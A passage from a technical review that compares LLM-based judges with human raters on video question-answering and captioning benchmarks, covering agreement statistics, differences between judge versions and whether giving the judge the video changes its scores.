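The judge's few errors also nearly cancel out, so its estimate of Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on these questions, 14.5%, is within the raters' range of 13.9% to 14.9%. Agreement is weaker on the answers the judge accepted, since each rater rejected about one in ten of them. Anyone using the judge to collect correct answers, for instance as training data, would have to account for these disagreements.

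Liu and colleagues do not report how often the human raters agreed with each other, but the counts set a lower limit. Whenever two raters disagree, one of them must also disagree with the judge, so any two raters disagreed on at most 47 answers and agreed on at least 93.8%. The judge agreed with the raters at a similar rate, but an exact comparison would need the missing human-human figure.

*HEICO-FOCUS* (Mayer, Luttner and colleagues, 2026) compares a GPT judge with people on short answers about surgical videos. Its questions are about sponges, needles and other objects that surgeons put into a patient's abdomen and have to account for afterwards. Fixed rules score answers such as numbers, times and yes or no. For free-text answers, gpt-oss-120b decides whether they mean the same as the reference. This is an open-weight OpenAI model, whereas earlier protocols used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

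For the validation, Mayer and colleagues selected 164 open-ended answers. Another judge, Llama 4 Maverick, had accepted half of them and rejected the other half, so the sample had enough of both. They then weighted the results to match the mix in the full set. A surgical resident and a surgical data science researcher independently graded every answer without seeing any judge's verdict. Mayer and colleagues do not say whether the two graders had access to the videos.

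| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and resident | 90.7% | 0.74 |
| Judge and researcher | 92.7% | 0.78 |
| Resident and researcher | 91.8% | 0.78 |

The judge agreed with each human rater about as well as the raters agreed with each other. With 164 answers, however, each percentage has a margin of error of at least four points in either direction, so the judge could be slightly better or worse than a third human rater. The sample also includes few answers about long recordings. A single image was the subject of 76 answers, a clip of up to five minutes was the subject of another 76, and only 12 concerned the longer videos that the benchmark was designed for. This shortage matters less for a judge that compares two texts than it would for one that has to watch the video.

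When the judge and the resident disagreed, the judge was usually stricter, rejecting 13 of the 15 disputed answers. It was stricter than the researcher on 7 of their 13 disagreements, which shows no clear pattern. The resident must therefore have accepted 10 more answers than the researcher. Mayer and colleagues conclude that human grading would, if anything, raise the accuracy of the models they tested. This is reasonable, but the increase would depend mostly on having a lenient rater like the resident.

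The kappas for HeiCo-FOCUS are clearly lower than those for Moment-Video, and differences in the answers the judges score may explain part of the gap. Nearly half of Moment-Video's questions ask for a count, and a mismatch such as "2" and "4 times" is easy to spot. HeiCo-FOCUS scores numerical answers with a fixed rule, so the judge scores only answers that leave some room for interpretation.

### Asking people whether the judge was right

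A researcher can also show raters the judge's verdict and ask whether it is correct. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin et al., 2026) did this for a benchmark of systems that search a video several hours long for the relevant passage and then answer a question from it. The judge was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is not a GPT model. Two graduate students worked independently as raters, and each saw the system's answer, the reference answer and the judge's verdict.

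Lee and colleagues ran two such exercises, one on a random sample of 600 verdicts from the whole benchmark and one on all 300 verdicts from a run on the test set.

| | Random sample | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts checked | 600 | 300 |
| Verdicts that both raters called wrong | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Judge-human agreement | Not reported | 95.8% |
| Judge-human kappa | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Human-human agreement | Not reported | 93.7% |
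| Human-human kappa | Not reported | 0.87 |

Lee and colleagues report that human raters upheld 99.0% of the verdicts on the test set. They count a verdict as upheld unless both raters rejected it. Both raters accepted 278 of the 300 verdicts (92.7%) and rejected 3, and they split on the other 19.

The two judge-human kappas, 0.61 for the random sample and 0.91 for the test set, are also hard to reconcile. If the mix of right and wrong answers was similar in both, a kappa of 0.61 would mean that the judge and the raters agreed on only about 82% of the random sample, a surprisingly large drop from 95.8% on the test set with the same judge and procedure. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 0.61, and it may instead measure whether the two raters objected to the same verdicts. That would be consistent with each rater objecting to about 3.5% of the verdicts. Calculated that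 way, the kappa for the test set would be only about 0.2, because the raters raised 25 objections between them but both objected to only 3 of the same verdicts. The difference between 0.61 and 0.91 is therefore not evidence that the judge did better on the test set.

Even the 0.91 is probably too high, because the raters had seen the judge's verdicts and may have gone along with them on borderline answers. An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Of 100 answers, 80 are clearly right or wrong and 20 are borderline. A blind rater agrees with the judge on all the clear answers and half of the borderline ones, for a total of 90. If the same rater sees the verdicts, defers to the judge on 80% of the borderline answers and decides the rest independently, agreement rises to 98, although the judge is no more accurate. Agreement between two such raters also rises, from 90 to about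 96, because both lean towards the judge's verdict.

In this example, the judge appears to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern and take it as a sign that the judge is as consistent with people as people are among themselves. But this pattern appears whenever raters object to few of the judge's verdicts and fewer than half of their objections coincide. It would appear even if they objected at random. Human-human agreement is therefore a poor benchmark in this design, because the raters' labels are not independent of the judge's.

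None of the four studies measured how much showing raters the verdict affects agreement. Comparing the kappa of 0.91 with those from the blind studies would not isolate this effect, because the judges, questions and raters also differ. Researchers could measure it directly by hiding the verdict from half the raters.

Showing raters the judge's verdict is still useful for finding errors. Raters who overturn a verdict are going against a suggestion, so the three verdicts that both raters rejected are probably mistakes. The results are best read as a minimum for the judge's error rate.

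### What makes these answers easy to judge

Only Mayer and colleagues tested a GPT judge against raters who clearly worked blind and also reported human-human agreement.

| Study | Judge | Did raters see the verdict? | Did raters see the video? | Judge-human agreement | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | Unclear | Probably | 97.0% | 97.5% for one expert against the joint verdict |
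| Liu and colleagues | Not named | No | No | 96.7–97.5% | At least 93.8%, from the counts |
| Mayer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, a GPT model | No | Unclear | 90.7% and 92.7% | 91.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, not a GPT model | Yes | No | 95.8% on the test set | 93.7% |

All four judges mark each answer right or wrong, so they don't have to assign partial credit. For most questions, they also have only one fact to check. Typical reference answers in Moment-Video are "4 deer" and the name of a button. In HeiCo-FOCUS, answers are supposed to include only the most relevant details, and free-text answers over 300 characters (roughly 50 words) automatically count as wrong. Lee and colleagues' sample answers are mostly single sentences about one thing, such as the colour of a watch, although a third of their questions concern movements or sequences of actions.

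Some sample answers in AutoEval-Video are as short as "The police car", but others are descriptive, such as four steps for installing a processor or a recipe with eight ingredients. Chen and colleagues do not separate the two kinds in their validation, so the 97.0% does not show how well GPT-4 judged either kind.

The benchmarks' designers also chose questions that a judge could grade. Liu and colleagues kept a question open-ended only if its answer was easy to standardize, and turned the others into multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues excluded subjective questions, such as what a man with a neutral expression is thinking. Lee and colleagues had another model answer each candidate question from the right passage of video, and dropped the question if the judge marked the answer wrong. Questions on which the judge tends to reject correct answers were therefore less likely to reach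 the validation.

Finally, these judges depend on a reference or a set of rules that settles the question, but some references don't settle it. Chen and colleagues give "The police car" as the answer to which of two vehicles is slower, but elsewhere they describe the clip as showing a police car overtaking a fire engine, so one of the two must be wrong. One question in Moment-Video is whether anything in an AI-generated clip of a basketball is inconsistent with the real world. According to the reference, the ball loses its bounce and then suddenly springs up again. Two models answered that the markings on the ball keep changing. If the markings do change, both answers are correct, but a judge that follows the reference has to reject them, as does a rater who hasn't seen the clip.

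## How much does the result depend on the judge model and on whether it sees the video?

The same answers can receive very different scores from different judges. On one benchmark, answers from the video model Video-LLaVA averaged 2.09 out of 3 with a GPT-3.5 judge and 0.90 with a GPT-4 judge. Judges that see the video also score differently from text-only judges, but the studies comparing them changed other things at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the video itself helps.

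### Five judges, one set of answers

*MMBench-Video* (Fang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) has 1,998 questions about 609 YouTube clips, each 30 seconds to six minutes long. Its reference answers average 8.4 words, compared with one or two in older datasets. A text-only judge scores each answer with a whole number from 0 (entirely incorrect) to 3 (entirely correct).

Fang and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having five models score answers from the open-source Video-LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the judges were date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and the fifth was Qwen2-72B, an open-weight language model.

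| Judge | Video-LLaVA | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 1.80 | 2.11 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.65 |

All five judges rank GPT-4o first, but they differ on the size of its lead. Its score is 17% higher than Video-LLaVA's with either GPT-3.5 judge, and 79% higher with the later GPT-4 judge. Fang and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 mostly gives scores of 2 and 3, which limits how far a better model can score above a weaker one. Video-LLaVA's scores from GPT-3.5 are higher than GPT-4o's scores from GPT-4, so a table that mixed the two judges could rank the weaker model first.

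GPT-4 Turbo might be biased towards GPT-4o's answers because the same company made both models. Qwen2-72B comes from a different company, and its gap of 0.65 lies between the gaps for the two GPT-4 versions. This is some evidence against a large bias, although Qwen2-72B could also happen to give higher scores to GPT-4o's style.

### The check against people

Fang and colleagues then drew 100 questions at random, and two of the authors rated both models' answers. The table gives the mean absolute error between each judge's scores and the average of the two human ratings.

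| Judge | Error on Video-LLaVA's answers | Error on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 0.89 | 0.685 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.98 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.36 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.36 | 0.255 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.41 | 0.320 |

GPT-3.5's errors were more than twice GPT-4's, and the newer version of GPT-3.5 was further from the human ratings than the older one. Qwen2-72B came close to GPT-4.

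A judge's mean absolute error limits how far its average score can be from the human average, though it doesn't show in which direction. If the 100 questions are typical of the whole benchmark, the human average for Video-LLaVA must be at least 1.11 to be within 0.98 of the newer GPT-3.5's 2.09, and at most 1.26 to be within 0.36 of the later GPT-4's 0.90. The newer GPT-3.5 therefore scored Video-LLaVA's answers about 0.8 to 1.0 points too high on average, which accounts for nearly all of its error. The same reasoning puts the human average for GPT-4o between about 1.6 and 1.9. The gap between the two models' human averages would then be roughly 0.4 to 0.75, which fits the scores from GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B better than those from GPT-3.5. These limits are approximate because they are based on only 100 questions.

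Fang and colleagues report only one measure of agreement, mean absolute error. Without a correlation or a kappa, it is unclear how well GPT-4 separates good answers from bad ones. Two invented sets of human ratings, both averaging 1.1, illustrate the problem.

| Human rating | Spread-out ratings | Bunched ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 answers | 15 answers |
| 1 | 25 answers | 65 answers |
| 2 | 20 answers | 15 answers |
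| 3 | 15 answers | 5 answers |
| Error of a judge that always gives 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

An error of 0.36 would be a good result on the first set, but on the second it would be barely better than giving every answer the same score.

Fang and colleagues also do not report how often the two authors' ratings agreed. When the ratings differ by one point, their average falls halfway between two whole numbers, so a judge that gives whole-number scores must be off by at least 0.5. If this happened on 30 of the 100 answers, even the best possible judge would have an error of 0.15. The paper does not say whether the raters watched the videos or knew which model had written each answer.

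They conclude that GPT-4 resists manipulation and scores without bias, but this experiment doesn't directly test either claim. It shows that GPT-4's scores are closer than GPT-3.5's to those of these two raters. Because the answers came from two models of very different quality, the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 can rank models that are nearly equal.

### When the judge changes version

The two GPT-4 versions gave GPT-4o almost the same score, but the later version scored Video-LLaVA 0.15 points lower than the earlier one did. Researchers therefore can't correct for a new version by shifting every score by the same amount.

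A shift of 0.15 is large compared with the differences between open-source models. The benchmark's main results cover eleven open-source video models, and the scores for Video-LLaVA and GPT-4o match those from the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Video-LLaVA is joint fourth among the eleven, with 1.05. The January version gave it 0.90, which would place it ninth if the other ten scores stayed the same. Those scores might also fall with the January version, but a researcher who tests one new model and copies the older scores would not know whether they do.

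Wu (2024) found in *FreeVA* that the version of GPT-3.5 used as the judge heavily influences results in studies that follow the Video-ChatGPT protocol. The default version also changed over time, so a script that requested GPT-3.5 without specifying a version could reach a different model a few months later. Two papers could therefore name the same judge and use the same prompt but report scores that are not comparable.

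Wu's published code prompts users to enter a version number, and he used the June 2023 version for his own experiments on how to give video frames to an image model. Using one version makes comparisons within his paper safer. For example, one method's accuracy on MSVD-QA was 69.6% with four frames and 68.9% with one. A difference that small would mean little if the two figures came from different versions of the judge.

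Researchers can fix this by keeping every model's answers and scoring them all again with one version of the GPT judge, as long as OpenAI still offers that version. With an open-weight judge such as Qwen2-72B, they can keep their own copy and repeat the scoring later.

### Judges that watch the video

A better text-only judge still depends on the reference answer. A judge that sees the video could check details the reference omits, such as the child's red helmet in the dog video, if it interprets the video correctly.

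*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests several video models as judges. Most of its experiments use CVRR-ES, a benchmark from *How Good is my Video-LMM?* (Khattak, Naeem and colleagues, 2025). CVRR-ES has 2,400 open-ended questions about 214 videos averaging 22 seconds. The questions cover 11 categories, including social context, the order of events, and actions that never happen in the video.

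The benchmark's own judge is text-only. According to its scoring instructions, *Comparing the Predicted Answers with Ground-Truth Answers using LLM-Assisted evaluation*, the judge receives the model's answer and the reference, then marks the answer correct or incorrect and scores it from 1 to 5. Khattak and colleagues report that people who answered the questions reached 96.67% accuracy. If the same judge scored those answers, it rejected only about 3% of them, so it rarely rejects a correct answer written by a person. The figure doesn't show how often the judge accepts a model's wrong answer or how closely its scores match human ratings.

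Liu and Zhang collected answers from five models. Judges given the video and the question scored each answer from 1 to 5. For comparison, text-only versions of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 read the answer and the reference and debated the score over several rounds, and another language model then set the final score.

As judges, the weaker video models gave nearly every answer a score of about 4. Video-LLaVA's average scores were between about 3.6 and 4.0 in almost every category, whichever model had written the answers. LLaMA-VID, another open-source video model, gave scores nearly as high. The debate's averages ranged from about 1.1 to 3.1. For both judges, weighted kappa with the debate, averaged over the five answering models, was between −0.04 and 0.04 in every category, as one would expect from judges that hardly vary their scores.

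GPT-4o did much better, with a kappa of 0.60 on social context, 0.55 on visual context, and 0.41 on average over all 11 categories. Its kappa was lowest, at 0.23, on questions about actions and scenes that do not appear in the video, partly because the scores there were lopsided. LLaMA-VID's answers in this category averaged 1.17 in the debate, so nearly all of them must have been scored 1, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary so little. GPT-4o also scored the same answers higher, at 1.92 on average.

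The published figures for the two remaining judges, GPT-4o mini and InternVL2, are less reliable because they contain duplicated rows. Liu and Zhang also tested InternVL2 on 1,000 questions from the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, and those results have no duplicated rows. The table shows the average scores from four judges, with the answering models in the debate's order.

| Answering model | Video-LLaVA as judge | InternVL2 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Text-only debate |
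|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.92 | 3.62 | 3.92 | 2.60 |
| Video-LLaVA | 4.00 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 2.09 |
| mPLUG-Owl-Video | 4.00 | 3.28 | 2.57 | 1.93 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 3.99 | 3.18 | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| Average kappa with the debate | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.44 | – |

Video-LLaVA gave a score of 4 to 3,917 of the 4,000 answers and ranked GPT-4o mini last, while the other three judges ranked it first. InternVL2 ranked Video-LLaVA last instead of second. GPT-4o and the debate ranked all four models in the same order, even though GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.85 points higher.

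### What the kappa figures mean

The formula that Liu and Zhang print for weighted kappa contains a mistake:

κ = 1 − (Σ w O) / (Σ w E), where w = 1 − ((α − β) / (k − 1))²

Here α and β are the two judges' ratings, k is the number of points on the scale, and O and E are the observed and expected frequencies, as in the standard formula. That formula needs weights that equal 0 when the ratings match, but the printed weights equal 1 when they match. With these weights, two judges in perfect agreement would get a kappa of 1 − 1/(Σ w E), which cannot be above zero.

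The published figures can't have come from the printed formula. On social context, GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.61 with the debate for LLaMA-VID's answers. For the printed formula to give that value, the two sets of scores would have to differ by more than three points on a typical answer. But GPT-4o gave these answers an average of 1.77 and the debate gave them 1.53, on a scale that starts at 1, so a typical difference that large is impossible. Liu and Zhang almost certainly used the standard calculation and misprinted the formula.

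A bigger problem is that the study did not use human ratings as its standard. Liu and Zhang assume that the debate is the most reliable judge because it has reference answers, and they list human expert assessment among the methods they did not explore. The kappa of 0.60 therefore measures how closely GPT-4o with the video matches a group of GPT models with the reference. GPT-4o is part of that group, so some of the agreement may come from tendencies it shows in both roles.

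When GPT-4o and the debate disagree, the results do not show which is right. On the Video-ChatGPT questions, GPT-4o scored GPT-4o mini's answers 1.32 points higher than the debate did. For the other three models, the difference was between 0.63 and 0.78. GPT-4o may favour a related model. Or GPT-4o mini may mention more details that are in the video but not in the reference, and lose points for them in the debate. Human raters who watched the videos could settle this.

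Liu and Zhang also note that judges that answer CVRR-ES questions more accurately agree more closely with the debate. Khattak and colleagues report accuracies on CVRR-ES of 15.92% for Video-LLaVA, 16.46% for LLaMA-VID and 75.03% for GPT-4o. A judge without a reference answer has to work out the right one itself, and a model that gets 84% of the questions wrong will often fail.

Liu and Zhang fine-tuned Video-LLaVA on videos, but its scores remained high and its kappa rose only slightly. They conclude that better understanding alone does not make a model a reliable judge. This may be true, but they do not report how much the fine-tuning improved the model's ability to answer the questions.

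The weak judges in this study were well behind newer systems by 2025. *DIVE* (2025), which describes a competition entry, reports accuracy on the CVRR-ES validation set of 81.49% for GPT-4.1 and 91.55% for its own system, which combines several models and tools. Video-LLaVA's near-zero kappa is therefore a poor guide to how newer video models would perform as judges.

### Why pooling judges did not help

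Liu and Zhang also tested whether several video-viewing judges do better than one. Video-LLaVA, LLaMA-VID, Video-ChatGPT and GPT-4o mini each reviewed an answer. GPT-4o then read their reviews along with the video, question and answer, and gave the final score. In a second version, GPT-4o received reviews only from judges chosen for their agreement with the debate in that category.

The table gives the average kappa with the debate, calculated from the published figures for each category. In five of the 11 categories, the averages with and without selection are the same, so the last column covers only the other six.

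| Judge | All 11 categories | Six categories where selection changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o with all reviews | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o with selected reviews | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Liu and Zhang say that selecting the judges brought no substantial improvement. In the six categories where selection changed the result, however, it recovered about two thirds of what GPT-4o had lost by reading all the reviews. It still did not beat GPT-4o alone, even though the judges were selected for agreeing with the same debate that served as the standard.

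Pooling works when judges make different mistakes that partly cancel out. Here the weak judges all give almost every answer a 4, so their mistakes don't cancel. Suppose GPT-4o correctly gives one answer a 1 and another a 4, while three other judges give both a 4. The averages of the four scores are 3.25 and 4, so the difference between the answers shrinks from 3 points to 0.75. GPT-4o did not have to average the scores, but its agreement with the debate fell after it read the reviews, which suggests that the reviews shifted its scores in a similar way.

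### Training a judge to watch videos

In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small video models to judge answers. They started with 25,000 existing examples, each with a video, an instruction and a good answer, which they treated as having a rating of 5. One model wrote worse answers aimed at ratings of 1 to 4, and a second model rated them. If a rating missed the target, the first model revised the answer using the second model's comments. This produced 103,825 rated answers without any human ratings. The team used them to train the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight video model.

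In one set of three tests, the judges picked the better of two answers. Machine-made ratings determined the "correct" choice in one test, and human preferences determined it in the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, using the better of two settings for each judge.

| Judge | Machine-made ratings | VideoAutoArena (human preferences) | Difficult pairs (human preferences) |
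|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 89.0 | 75.3 | 89.0 |
| VideoJudge-7B, after training | 98.6 | 87.5 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 91.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.0 | 89.8 | 94.5 |

Training improved the 7B model on all three tests, but it clearly beat the largest model only on the machine-made ratings, which came from the same process as its training data. The percentages for the two human tests are consistent with samples of 255 and 237 pairs, which would put the trained model six and two correct choices behind the 72B model, respectively. This is still a good result for a judge a tenth of the size. The later conference abstract of *VideoJudge* is more cautious than the first version and claims that the 7B judge beats or equals larger ones on three of four benchmarks.

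For the difficult pairs, two people compared answers meant to earn ratings of 2 and 3, where the machine ratings had been least certain. They agreed on 94.8% of 250 pairs, with a kappa of 0.895. Waheed and colleagues kept only the pairs they agreed on, so the test leaves out the cases that people found ambiguous.

Results for single scores are less encouraging. Waheed and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of video captions in VATEX-Eval. They used root mean squared error, which is like mean absolute error but penalises large misses more. Training reduced the error from 2.36 to 1.46 for the 7B model and from 2.27 to 1.33 for the 3B model. If the human ratings use the same 1 to 5 scale, a judge that always gave a 3 would have an error of at most 2, so both untrained models would be worse than that, and the trained ones would still miss by well over a point. A text-only model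 with 0.6 billion parameters had an error of 1.44, about the same as the trained 7B judge, although it performed poorly on other tests. A low error here may reflect scores near the middle of the scale more than good judgment.

The judge's temperature setting, which controls how random its output is, also affects the result. When Waheed and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the untrained 3B judge's correlation with the target ratings fell from 0.56 to 0.42.

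### Does the video itself make the difference?

Waheed and colleagues report that text-only judges from the Qwen3 family do worse than judges from the Qwen2.5-VL family that see the video, and conclude that video input is crucial. But the largest text-only judge had 14 billion parameters and the largest judge that saw the video had 72 billion, and comparing models of similar size gives a different result.

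| Test | Qwen3-4B, text-only | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with video | Qwen3-8B, text-only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with machine-made ratings, first set | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Correlation with machine-made ratings, second set | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Error against human ratings (lower is better) | 2.42 | 2.27 | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| How often a correct answer scores above a wrong one, long videos | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

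The text-only judge did better in five of these eight comparisons. However, these judges were unusual because they were given a detailed description of the video instead of a reference answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions, so a small text-only judge could use the output of a much larger video model. A good description may be more useful to a judge than frames it cannot interpret well, but these comparisons do not show that a brief reference answer would work equally well.

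Neither study had one judge score the same answers with and without the video, with nothing else changed. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, the text-only judges had the reference but the judges that saw the video did not. Waheed and colleagues came closest by varying how many frames their trained judge could see. Its correlation with the target ratings rose as the limit increased from 30 frames to about 120, then levelled off. They did not test the judge without any frames.

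## On which dimensions do judges and people disagree?

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 compared judges with people on several dimensions of video answers. Together, they do not show any one dimension that judges generally get wrong. Each study chose its own dimensions, judge and statistic. Some of the lowest agreement figures are for whether a system understood its task and whether a description is detailed enough, but low agreement does not always mean that the judge did a poor job of scoring.

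### The figures side by side

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVidBench*, report the widest range of correlations. Their judge scores trajectories, which are written records of the steps a system took before it chose an answer, such as which part of the video it inspected and what it found there. Each trajectory gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five dimensions:

- Task understanding: whether the system worked on the right question.
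- Evidence coverage: whether it found the evidence on a list prepared in advance.
- Evidence grounding: whether its observations match that evidence.
- Evidence completeness: whether it searched enough of the video, for questions where this matters.
- Reasoning faithfulness: whether its answer follows from what it found.

Two authors rated 100 trajectories from five systems' attempts at 20 questions. They used the judge's rubric, had the same information as the judge, and did not know which system produced each trajectory.

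Three studies tested judges on captions. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to score how faithfully captions describe a clip's sounds and images. *G-VEval* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score captions of very short clips for accuracy, completeness, conciseness and relevance. *MedGRPO* (Su, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to compare captions of medical videos with references on five clinical dimensions.

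The other two studies used longer texts. *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on descriptions of social interactions. *Assessing LVLM alignment for the Evaluation of Automatic Video Commentary Generation* (Shimomoto, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, not peer-reviewed) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on running commentaries.

| Study | Judge | Sample | Statistic | Agreement with people |
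|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 trajectories | Pearson | Task understanding 0.39, reasoning faithfulness 0.58, completeness 0.60, coverage 0.71, grounding 0.75; overall 0.77 |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 200 captions | Spearman | Video fidelity 0.73, audio fidelity 0.82 |
| Tong and colleagues | GPT-4o | Captions of 150 clips | Kendall | Relevance 0.53, completeness 0.58, conciseness 0.59, accuracy 0.61; average score 0.63 |
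| Su and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 30 samples | Pearson | 0.977 for the five dimensions together |
| Mathur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 descriptions of 50 videos | F1 | From 0.75 for answer detail to 0.94 for following the prompt |
| Shimomoto and colleagues | GPT-4o | Commentaries on 5% of the test videos | Kendall | 0.37 for three dimensions together |

The rows use different statistics, so their figures can't be compared directly. For normally distributed scores without ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.55 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of about 0.76. The coefficients from Tong and colleagues look lower than most of those from An and colleagues, but they may reflect equally close agreement.

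Even within one study, many of the differences are too small to interpret. If the 100 trajectories were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.21 to 0.54 for task understanding, which has a correlation of 0.39, and about 0.65 to 0.82 for grounding, which has a correlation of 0.75. The true intervals are wider because five trajectories share each question, but the correlation for task understanding is probably still lower than the one for grounding. The correlations for reasoning faithfulness (0.58) and coverage (0.71) are too close to separate with any confidence.

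The order of the dimensions can also change with the judge's input. Tong and colleagues had GPT-4o score the captions against human-written references alone, three frames of the clip alone, and both together.

| What GPT-4o received | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.604 | 0.542 | 0.552 | 0.525 |
| Frames only | 0.553 | 0.497 | 0.622 | 0.534 |
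| References and frames | 0.614 | 0.576 | 0.585 | 0.530 |

GPT-4o agreed with the experts most closely on accuracy when it had references and on conciseness when it did not. This makes some sense, since a judge can see that a caption is wordy without knowing what other people wrote about the clip. But each coefficient is uncertain by about ±0.08, and the study does not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

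### Three reasons for a low coefficient

A coefficient can be low because the scores hardly vary, because the dimension is too vague for anyone to score consistently, or because the judge scores it badly. Two other figures help distinguish these cases.

| Reason | How often the judge and a human rater give the same score | How well human raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scores hardly vary | Very often | They usually give the same score, but their correlation may also be low |
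| The dimension is vague | Less often | Poorly |
| The judge scores badly | Less often | Well |

The first reason An and colleagues give for their result on task understanding is that the judge and the people both gave most trajectories the maximum score, so the correlation depends on the few others. An invented set of 100 trajectories shows how strong this ceiling effect can be.

| | Human rater gives 2 | Human rater gives 1 |
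|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 2 | 89 | 4 |
| Judge gives 1 | 4 | 3 |

On task understanding, the judge and the human rater give the same score to 92 of the 100 trajectories, but the correlation is only 0.39. If the judge had agreed with the human rater on two more of the trajectories the human scored 1, the correlation would have been 0.60, enough to move task understanding from the bottom of the list to the middle.

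The ceiling effect is a plausible explanation, but An and colleagues do not report how often the judge and the raters gave the same score, or how well the two raters agreed with each other. Another of their experiments provides some indirect evidence. The judge scored trajectories once using the list of required evidence and once using the annotators' original explanations of the answer, and they correlated the two sets of scores.

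| Dimension | Judge with people | Judge with itself, using two kinds of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Task understanding | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning faithfulness | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Evidence completeness | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Evidence grounding | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Task understanding has the lowest correlation in both columns, as expected if its scores hardly vary. Reasoning faithfulness has the highest correlation when the same judge scores twice but the second lowest with people. The judge seems to apply a fairly stable standard that the raters do not fully share. Either the judge's standard is wrong or the raters were inconsistent, and telling which would require a human-human correlation for this dimension. The two columns may also come from different sets of trajectories, so the comparison is only suggestive.

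### When the definition leaves room

Two people can notice the same fault in an answer and take points off different dimensions. Under the criteria that Tong and colleagues use, a caption loses points for conciseness if it contains unnecessary details, and for relevance if it contains irrelevant information. If a caption of a cooking clip ends with a remark about the weather, one rater might lower the conciseness score while another lowers the relevance score. Their scores would then disagree on both dimensions.

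This may be one reason why the average of the four scores has a higher coefficient than any single score, since the average is the same whichever dimension loses the points. Tong and colleagues expect separate dimensions to make human raters more consistent, but the conference paper gives no figure for agreement among its experts.

Narrower definitions leave less room for this kind of disagreement. Selvakumar and colleagues tell their judge to ignore everything a caption says about the images when scoring audio fidelity, and to deduct points for invented sounds. One of the scored examples in the prompt gives 0.25 out of 1 to a caption that mentions a drill but misses the music and a man speaking, and adds birdsong, rustling and a sigh that are not in the reference. Two graduate students learned the same rubric and could ask about anything unclear before rating the captions.

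The sample probably raised the correlation for audio, so the higher figure does not show that sound is easier to judge than images. The researchers had replaced the soundtracks of half the 200 clips with unrelated ones to test whether models use the audio. In the main experiments, captions scored about 60% for audio fidelity on normal clips and 23% on altered ones. Mixing the two groups spreads out the audio scores, which raises the correlation. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.25, and people see the same gap between the groups as the judge, a correlation of 0.72 within each group becomes 0.82 in the mixed sample. This effect could account for audio's entire advantage over video fidelity, which had a correlation of 0.73.

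People wrote the audio references, while GPT-4.1 wrote the video references and the researchers corrected them where necessary. The students read the same texts as the judge and did not watch the clips, so neither coefficient measures whether the captions were accurate.

### Signs of real disagreement

Of the six studies, only Mathur and colleagues report agreement between human raters on each dimension. They had ten models describe 50 one-minute videos of people interacting, once in general terms and once in response to a question. Two paid raters watched each video and scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 on six dimensions for each task.

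To measure agreement, the study uses an F1 score for two classes, which for any two raters is:

F1 = 2 × (answers both raters pass) / (answers the first passes + answers the second passes)

The table lists the dimensions by how far Gemini 2.5 Pro falls below the human-human figure. All figures are percentages.

| Dimension | Task | Human-human | Human and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human and InternVL3-78B |
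|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer detail | Question | 82.0 | 75.2 | 89.2 |
| Answer detail | General | 86.0 | 80.7 | 90.5 |
| Relevant interactions | Question | 83.9 | 78.9 | 89.7 |
| Individuals | General | 83.1 | 78.8 | 88.9 |
| Relevant context | Question | 85.2 | 82.5 | 90.5 |
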